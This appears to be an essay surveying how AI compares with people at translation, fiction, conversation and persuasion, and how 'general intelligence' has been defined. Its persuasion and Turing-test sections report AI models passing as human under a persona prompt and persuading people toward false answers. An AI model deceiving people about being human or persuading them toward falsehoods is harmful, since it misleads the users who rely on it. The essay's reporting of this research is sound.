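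People still translate better than machines when texts are chosen for their difficulty. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 such texts in 109 languages. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman, but holders of a men's record are men. The leading systems all used *sestra*. Each contributor had to find a text that at least eight of ten systems mistranslated, translate it correctly, and write rules that any good translation must satisfy. A second contributor then checked the example.

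On a subset of 911 texts, the best of 29 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules about 42% of the time, while the human translations did so about 99% of the time. That gap means little by itself, because an example was included only if most machines failed it and the human translation passed. In a fairer test, 22 bilingual annotators rated translations of 317 examples, giving the human versions 81.4 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. The model therefore failed to meet even the weak standard, but the margin was small for texts that people had picked to defeat machines. When the annotators also saw the rules, the gap grew to more than 20 points, so they had apparently missed some of the errors or thought them less serious than the contributors did.

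When Zouhar and colleagues showed the models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some rules more or less state the answer, for example that "babka" means a pastry in this sentence, but a model would still need to know Czech to use a hint about *sestra*. When the models had to write their own rules first, the pass rate reached only 13.0%. The human lead on these texts therefore seems to come mainly from noticing what could go wrong, which takes common sense about the world, and much less from command of the target language.

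Machines are harder to compare with people in languages with little written text. About a fifth of the benchmark's entries outside English are in such languages, but the overall score combines them with German and Chinese. In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues noted that people beat machines on every task in a well-known set of cross-language tests, by eight points overall, but that evidence is now old. The human lead may still last longest in languages with little text, because models, unlike children, learn a language mostly from text.

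Literature is another exception, according to *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026).

### Literary prose

Original prose has no answer key, so a good comparison depends on the judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, a writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. The writers had no time limit and were paid $75 a passage. Three leading models of 2024 worked from the same material. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages without knowing which was human. No writer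 judged a pair that included their own work.

The trained writers picked the machine's passage as the better written about 27% of the time, while the general readers picked it about 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained one of the models, GPT-4o, further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate. After this training, the trained writers chose the machine's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The extra training had apparently removed the clichés and other features that made machine prose recognisable. A detection program that had recognised 97% of the earlier machine passages caught 3% of the new ones.

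This is a careful experiment by the four checks, with skilled people, decent pay and blind judges, but it has one clear imbalance. The model was retrained on everything the author had published, while a writer who didn't already know the author's work had 20 passages to go on. The machine's advantage was in style, which is fully part of language, but it depended on more reading than most people would do for $75.

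The result meets the weak standard. Each machine passage competed with the work of three writers, so it beat the typical writer, but nobody measured whether it beat the best of the 28. The medium standard makes no sense here, because three paragraphs have no average. The machine also competed with good young writers imitating Han Kang, not with Han Kang herself. General readers disagreed with one another about quality almost as often as chance would predict, so their 70% reflects many different tastes more than a shared judgment. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times*, in which 54% of the preferences of more than 86,000 readers were for the machine, which is close to a tie.

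A 450-word passage doesn't test plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that language models could not yet keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words without human help, although they expected that models eventually would. They didn't measure this, and newer models have since replaced the ones they wrote about. Blind comparisons of whole novels would also take much more of the judges' time than comparisons of excerpts, because a novel takes many hours to read.

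### Passing for a person

Machines have now won the Turing test, a contest in conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had judges talk for five minutes to either a person or a machine. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so people were still ahead. A year later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at once. This is the usual version of the test, and it is probably harder for the machine. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they weren't just guessing.

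GPT-4.5 managed this only when instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, it won 36% of the time.

A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it was better than the average participant at seeming human and formally met the weak standard. This is an odd way to outperform people, because the real people were human whatever they wrote. GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of how a person writes. The judges' reasons were mostly about style and the flow of the exchange, and one judge chose a witness because it had made an error. Few judges said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but those who did were right most often. Experienced judges might therefore have done considerably better than these students and paid volunteers.

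Jones and Bergen delayed the machine's messages in the experiment, so speed couldn't help it. Knowledge was a handicap, since a witness who knew too much looked like a machine. That leaves tone and choice of words as the source of the machine's advantage, which makes the experiment one of the clearest cases of an advantage in language itself.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a better test of whether a machine can achieve something with words, because an experimenter can measure how far people change their minds. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) set up a quiz with 1,242 participants. Some participants tried to persuade others by text message to choose right or wrong answers, with a bonus for the most successful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was more persuasive than these participants, towards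 both true and false answers. All the persuaders knew the right answers to the factual questions, so the model's advantage didn't come just from knowing them. But the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel, so the result meets only the weak standard.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried much harder to find people who might out-persuade an AI. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

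| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
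| Leading AI models | Instructions to rely on information | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and they could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their results improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. In the same experiment, the AI led them by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

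The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. So Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace. It lost its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Their explanation is that much of the persuasion comes from factual claims, and that an unrestricted AI can fit in more of them. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When the AI had to be brief, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment.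 False claims seem to have been about as persuasive as true ones.

This explanation is plausible and probably accounts for most of the result, but it is incomplete. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and nobody varied the number of claims at random. The debaters' performance is also hard to explain this way. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they ended up with fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. Yet for the AI, roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of four points. Each of the debaters' claims must have had more effect, or they had some other strength that the count doesn't capture.

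The unrestricted AI meets both the weak and the strong standard. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. No one can say whether the AI meets the super-strong standard, because that would require knowing which human would have done best with each listener. Its advantage over experts comes from its speed and how much it can say. Its advantage over ordinary people doesn't come only from these, since even the restricted AI did about five points better than the random laypeople.

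The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a second decision about donating. The rules of the chat may also have held the human persuaders back somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while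 they waited for a reply. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might also do better than the debaters and canvassers did.

### Emotional and social understanding

Machines had already done well at two narrow social tasks, reading states of mind from photographs of eyes and predicting what people consider appropriate. Conversations test something closer to everyday social skill, though less precisely. Jones and Bergen found that judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or personal experience in half of the three-way Turing test games. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine. A model can talk about a bad day at work convincingly enough for five minutes, whether or not it understands much about such experiences.

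The people whom Hackenburg and colleagues asked to donate rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. These ratings are not a reliable measure of empathy, because the AI had also convinced more people, and people who have just agreed with someone tend to think well of them. In the policy experiments, limiting the AI to short, slow messages lowered ratings of how understood people felt by about seven points, so part of that feeling came from the length and speed of the replies.

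Both research teams paired strangers who communicated only by typing. This setup suits a language model and removes much of what people rely on with each other, such as a face, a voice and a shared past. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against a friend or a family doctor. They are less sure that meeting in person would help the human side. In recent studies of political messages, video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

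## Choosing the range of tasks that generality covers

Whether translating or persuading better than most people makes a machine more general depends on the range of tasks that generality covers. That range could be every task a computer could in principle perform, every task humans can do, every task people do for pay, or every task that matters. The same machine can be general on one range and narrow on another. The choice of range also determines whether a machine needs language to count as general.

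*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the broadest range, measuring how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate. AI companies usually choose the range of tasks that people do, as *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) shows. Google wants AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had already suggested in 2005 that a machine at human level should be able to do the jobs people get paid for.

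Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, sort definitions of general intelligence by the range of tasks they cover and by whether a system must already do those tasks or only be able to learn them. The table applies both criteria to the main definitions.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Doing or learning |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment | Doing, but the agent has to learn each environment as it goes |
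| Hassabis | Pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Doing |
| Google | Most cognitive tasks humans can do | Doing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Doing |
| Nilsson | Tasks people do for pay | Doing |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Doing |
| Chollet | Any stated set of tasks, with human-like generality as the goal | Learning, judged by its efficiency |
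| Goldfeder and colleagues | Anything humans can do, plus other useful tasks | Learning, judged by its speed |

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a good definition should be feasible, consistent and testable, and that every earlier definition in the table fails at least one of these requirements. They call the human-based definitions inconsistent because humans are specialised, so a system that matches them isn't general. This is mostly an objection to the word "general". An employer or a regulator may have good reasons to care about the range of tasks humans can do, even if that range isn't called general.

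The phrase "every task humans can do" is also ambiguous, which is a more practical problem. Probably no single person can perform surgery, play the cello, speak Finnish and repair a jet engine, but humanity as a whole can do all of these. Fletcher and Khan point out that companies rarely specify whether they mean the best human, an average one or all of humanity together. A machine that could do everything one well-educated adult can do would still lack most human skills.

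### Work that people do for pay

Pay seems to solve this problem because it provides both a list of tasks and a weight for each. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job and passes if the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann counts AI as "transformative", a term he prefers to AGI, once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

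Weighting tasks by pay leaves out unpaid work, however. By this standard, a nanny who looks after a child does economically valuable work, but a parent who does the same thing doesn't. Pay also changes when machines take over a task. Suppose an economy has only two jobs, each with half of all wages, and a machine learns to do one of them very cheaply. Wages for that job fall to almost nothing, and the other job now accounts for nearly all wages. Weighted by wages, the share of work the machine can do has fallen from half to almost none, though the machine has lost no ability. Fixing the list of jobs and their weights at a certain date avoids this, but then new jobs don't count.

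Profit is an even worse standard. According to Fletcher and Khan, leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. This mattered because their agreement excluded Microsoft from the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI built. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold gives companies reasons to delay declaring AGI or to keep its definition vague. Profit also doesn't measure the range of tasks a system can do, since a system that only chose which advertisements to show people could in principle earn that much.

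### Every computable task

Universal intelligence is meant to avoid human preferences altogether. Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make each part of that definition precise.

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. A good agent always guesses one, which is right half the time. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers use food, because they can't assume that the agent understands instructions.

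The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so this value lies between 0 and 1. The set $E$ contains every computable environment that meets this condition. As far as anyone knows, a computer could simulate the physical world, so the restriction to computable environments probably excludes little that matters.

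There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

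$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

In words, it is the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up over all of them.

In a toy example with three environments, a specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while an all-rounder earns half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
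|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins, although it is useless in two of the three environments. Adding more environments doesn't help the all-rounder much. If the weights kept halving forever, they would add up to 1, and an agent that earned 0.5 in every environment would only tie with the specialist. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this criticism of the real measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits.

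Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. The low score is partly a penalty for specialising in something complicated, rather than for narrowness alone. In the toy case, a specialist in environment C would get 0.125, a quarter of what the specialist in A gets, though both are equally narrow.

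A high enough total guarantees breadth. In the toy case, an agent can score above 0.75 only by earning something in all three environments, because A and B together are worth 0.75. Legg and Hutter similarly claim that a very high score on the full measure requires good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones. The measure is therefore reliable for identifying extremely general agents but not for comparing mediocre ones, which is what most judges need to do.

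The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs them the reference machine. Changing it alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. If a different reference machine swapped the weights of A and C, the specialist in A would fall to 0.125, while the all-rounder would still score 0.4375.

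This is a serious problem for the claim that the measure is objective. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a suitable reference machine can make almost the whole score depend on any single chosen environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped to invent it. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but they acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right machine. Even the broadest range of tasks therefore requires someone to decide which tasks matter more.

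Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large random sample of environments, with a computable substitute for $K$. The C-Test, a related test made up of sequence puzzles, already uses such a substitute and has produced plausible results with people. In one easy puzzle, test-takers must work out which letter follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m).

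People might not score especially well on the full measure, which ignores human preferences. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would score about as high as people.

### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the broadest range as unfeasible, citing the no free lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem makes a more specific claim. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points, each of which has one of finitely many values. A problem $f$ is any assignment of values to points. An algorithm $a$ examines $m$ different points one after another, and it may use the values it has seen to choose the next point. If $d$ is a possible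 sequence of observed values, then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2)$$

If we give every possible problem the same weight, all algorithms perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values they find.

Suppose a player can open two of three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. The player will find at least one prize in exactly six of the eight possible arrangements, whatever rule they follow, even if they use the contents of the first box to choose the second.

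Now suppose the first two boxes always match, so that either both contain a prize or neither does. That leaves only four possible arrangements. A player who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of those arrangements, while a player who opens boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three. The second strategy is better because it suits the problems that can occur.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state that all algorithms do equally well on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. The set of arrangements in which the first two boxes match doesn't meet this condition. If only box 3 contains a prize, moving the prize to box 1 produces an arrangement outside the set, because the first two boxes no longer match.

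In a similar theorem about learning, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 were equally likely, 10 would be no better a guess than 58.

These theorems show that nothing can learn without assumptions, and that an algorithm that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. They don't rule out a single learner that does well on the problems the world contains. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that the uniform average is misleading because almost all possible data have no pattern. For a long string of bits picked at random, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter could produce it is at most about one in 500,000. Real data are usually far more compressible, so a learner that prefers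 simple patterns can do well on many real problems and lose only on problems that hardly ever arise.

Legg and Hutter use the same reply to defend universal intelligence. Their measure doesn't weight environments uniformly, so the standard theorems don't apply to it. Wolpert and Macready also accept that the problems people face are never uniformly distributed. But they warn that the existence of some structure in the world doesn't alone justify using any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit that structure. Defenders of general learners sometimes overlook this warning.

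The usual answer is that simplicity is the relevant structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a learner that prefers simple explanations can exploit patterns without knowing in advance what kind they will be. Goldblum and colleagues provide some evidence that this works in practice. They converted tables of airline delay and advertisement click data into images, then trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables had no spatial structure. This is good evidence that learners can transfer their assumptions across very different subjects, although predicting flight delays is much easier than most of what people do.

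Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They cite AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures far better than earlier methods because its developers designed it for that one task. They conclude that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

Specialists often do win, but the calculation assumes that a system has to learn every task separately. A child who learns to read doesn't need to learn again for each new book. Goldblum and colleagues point to a long trend in which a few general kinds of neural network replaced methods designed for particular tasks in vision and language. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have enough in common. How much performance a system loses by covering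 more tasks is an empirical question, and the answer is different for folding proteins and laundry than for learning French and Italian.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts how the same disagreement became public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and their generality is an illusion. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore many possible lines of play.

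Demis Hassabis replied online that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he claimed that brains can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because he thinks that brains, like current AI models, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hassabis also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

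Goldfeder and colleagues, on LeCun's side, answered that real brains have limited resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. A grid of 10 by 10 black or white squares can show $2^{100}$ different pictures, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to sort the pictures into two groups. A brain that stored 100 terabytes, a rough estimate based on synapses, could represent at most $2^{8\times10^{14}}$ of these ways, which is an extremely small fraction. An older forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, makes a similar point by noting that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine picked at random.

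But this standard is too strict to be useful. Nearly all of those ways of sorting pictures are patternless, so a chimpanzee, a physicist and a superintelligence would all score practically zero. Hassabis's standard is too lenient, because it would count a home computer from the 1980s as just as general as a brain. With unlimited time and memory, that computer could run any learning program ever written. Humans can learn much more than chimpanzees in one lifetime with the brains they have, and neither standard captures this difference. LeCun's side is right that resources matter, but a mind with limited resources can still be general.

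The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point in *general intelligence*, using the scrambled codes called hashes. Suppose you choose a long random string and compute its hash. A trivial program that contains the string can then identify what produced the hash, which no other mind in the universe could do if the hash is secure. So a tiny specialized program can beat a superintelligence at something, which means that no mind is perfectly general. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to conclude from this that there is nothing remarkable about how much more widely humans learn than chimpanzees, and he is right. Failing to reverse a hash is very weak evidence that a person's intelligence is narrow, because the task is designed to be impossible.

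Yudkowsky also suggests why one kind of mind can learn so many things. In his example, a ship's captain, a smith and a spearman all have to control their movements, correct errors as they go and combine small actions into longer plans, though an ancient Greek would have thought they had little in common. Better machinery for this shared work would improve all their skills at once. He admits that the example is greatly simplified and that tasks don't always share so much, since programs became superhuman at Go without becoming general.

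If generality has to be relative to some set of tasks and some amount of resources, claims of generality should state both. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proposes that anyone who calls a system an AGI should specify four things: the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar also proves that if a critic may choose the frequencies after seeing the system, the system's guaranteed average score is no better than its score on its worst task, because the critic can ask for that task every time.

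Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without these details are undefined rather than false. That is a little too strong, since people can usually agree that a human is more general than a calculator without specifying any frequencies. Closer comparisons do need them, as in the toy case, where changing only the weights reversed the ranking of the specialist and the all-rounder.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

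Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure this by how fast the system learns new skills. SAI is an improvement in some respects, because it doesn't require a system to know everything in advance and it includes abilities that people lack, such as navigating by echoes.

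The definition departs from human standards less than it appears to, though. It uses humans to set both the list of tasks and the level a system has to exceed, and only the additional tasks lie outside the human range. Goldfeder and colleagues might reply that they objected only to calling the human range general, not to comparing machines with people. But they also say that fixing benchmarks to human performance has little to do with becoming superhuman, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a system to exceed humans.

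The paper also defines SAI in two ways. In the abstract, SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* they can do, while in the formal definition it can learn to exceed them at *any* task they can do. A system that can't learn to whistle would fail the formal definition but could still meet the abstract's. Usefulness matters in the formal definition only for deciding which non-human tasks count, and some limit is needed there because infinitely many of those tasks are useless.

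Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, but mention economic value and agreement within a society as possible standards. The choice affects what counts as SAI, though they say it hardly affects their argument. By economic value, predicting tiny movements in share prices would be very important and understanding the songs of a rare bird would be minor, but a society might vote the other way. Both standards depend on what people want, so judging tasks by their importance brings back a human standard. SAI is therefore not neutral between human and non-human interests. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the people who build and use machines have to decide what they want from them.

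SAI is also difficult to test. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because a judge would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't shorten the list, since a system might learn board games in an hour and never learn to cook. A judge would still have to pick a sample of tasks and decide how much each one counts. Speed is also ambiguous, because a system might need fewer examples than a person but far more electricity.

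Specialisation and generality may be compatible, depending on what counts as one system. Suppose a company has a program that can build and train a new specialist for any task on request. Each specialist is narrow, but the program and its specialists together can learn almost anything, so the whole arrangement would be very general on a definition based on learning.

### Whether each range requires language

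**Every computable task.** An agent can score well on this range without language. A conversation with an English speaker is one environment among infinitely many, and it takes a very long program to describe an English speaker. If the program needed a million bits, the weight of that environment would be $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so failing there would have almost no effect on an agent's score. An ideal agent would still do its best to learn English there, because it tries to maximise reward in every environment. A strange enough reference machine could reverse this weighting by making English conversation the simplest environment.

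If generality covers every task humans can do, a machine needs language, since nearly everyone can hold a conversation. Google's phrase "most cognitive tasks" would in theory allow a machine without language, but such a machine could hardly qualify, because so many human tasks involve reading, writing or following spoken instructions. It matters more whether the definition requires a machine to do the tasks already or only to be able to learn them. A machine that had never encountered a word would fail the first requirement, but it could meet the second if it could pick up a language as a child does.

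If generality covers every task people do for pay, whether a machine without language could qualify depends on the threshold and on how much pay goes to work that needs language. If such work received 60% of all pay, the machine could do at most the other 40% and would fall short of a threshold of half. If it received only 40%, the machine could pass by welding, driving and sorting parcels. Mann's test is stricter than his threshold suggests, because the employer must not find out that the worker is an AI. Even an excellent robot welder might fail if it couldn't talk to its colleagues.

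**Every task that matters.** Any list of important tasks will almost certainly include language. The formal definition of SAI applies to language whether or not it is important, because humans can use language and the system must be able to learn to exceed them at it. A machine can exceed people at translation or persuasion, and can know more words than any one speaker. But no machine can exceed English speakers as a whole at saying what English words mean, so if SAI required a machine to outdo the whole community at every linguistic task, nothing could qualify.

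## Why superhuman skill at one task is not counted as general intelligence

Every definition of generality covers more than one task, so a machine that only plays chess meets none of them. Many people once expected a machine that played chess at champion level to be generally intelligent. This was reasonable, because every player they had seen at that level could also learn many other things.

### From the pocket calculator to AlphaFold

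A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, but even people who think current AI systems are generally intelligent don't think a calculator is. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take this position. Engineers built the rules of arithmetic into a calculator's circuits, and it cannot learn any others.

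Chess once seemed to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program good enough to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes similar hopes among psychologists. Allen Newell pointed out in 1973 that people use planning, memory, perception and several kinds of learning when they play chess, and researchers assumed that a champion program would need all of these too.

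Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with very little of the broad ability that a person can use to learn chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. These methods were of little use for anything except similar board games. It was a mistake to infer what a task requires from how people do it, because a machine can reach the same level by a much narrower method.

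Later systems relied less on human instructions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then had it play against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, was given the rules but no human games. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out, and it predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence better than the leading scientists can.

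A calculator merely follows instructions, and Deep Blue largely did too, but AlphaZero found its own strategies. Most researchers still don't count AlphaZero and its relatives as generally intelligent, so their reason can't be that narrow machines merely follow instructions. The definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain.

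### Plans that leave the board

Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of AlphaGo with a prank phone call. A player who wanted to win by any means could phone the opponent in the middle of the night to make them play worse the next day. AlphaGo could never have found this plan, because its plans consisted entirely of legal moves on a Go board. Finding it would have required knowing not only how to dial a phone, but also that the opponent was human, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a ringing phone wakes them.

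AlphaGo was limited more by what it could learn than by its lack of a telephone or other ways to act outside the game. Its network could only choose points on the board, so a telephone line would have made no difference until engineers rebuilt the network and trained it again. A prisoner who could communicate only by placing Go stones would still be generally intelligent, and could soon learn to use a telephone if given one. A real Go match also depends on sleep, nerves, prize money and much else, and a system that can't learn about these things can influence the match only through its moves.

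The most direct reason not to count superhuman skill at one task as general intelligence is that a system can have that skill and still be unable to do other tasks, even related ones. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's shape but can't plan the experiment that would check the prediction.

### How a system acquires its skill

Chollet thinks skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it meets along with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice, such a program could master any video game, but its ability to handle anything new would be tiny and would never grow.

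OpenAI Five became skilled at the video game Dota 2 by training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. With the notation slightly simplified, the intelligence of a system over an agreed set of tasks is

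$$I=\underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the judge places on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability that the system goes through it. The fraction matters most. Its numerator, $GD$, is the generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the system must go beyond its training to succeed at the task. Its denominator adds the system's priors $P$, the relevant knowledge it started with, to its experience $E$, the relevant information it took in during training.

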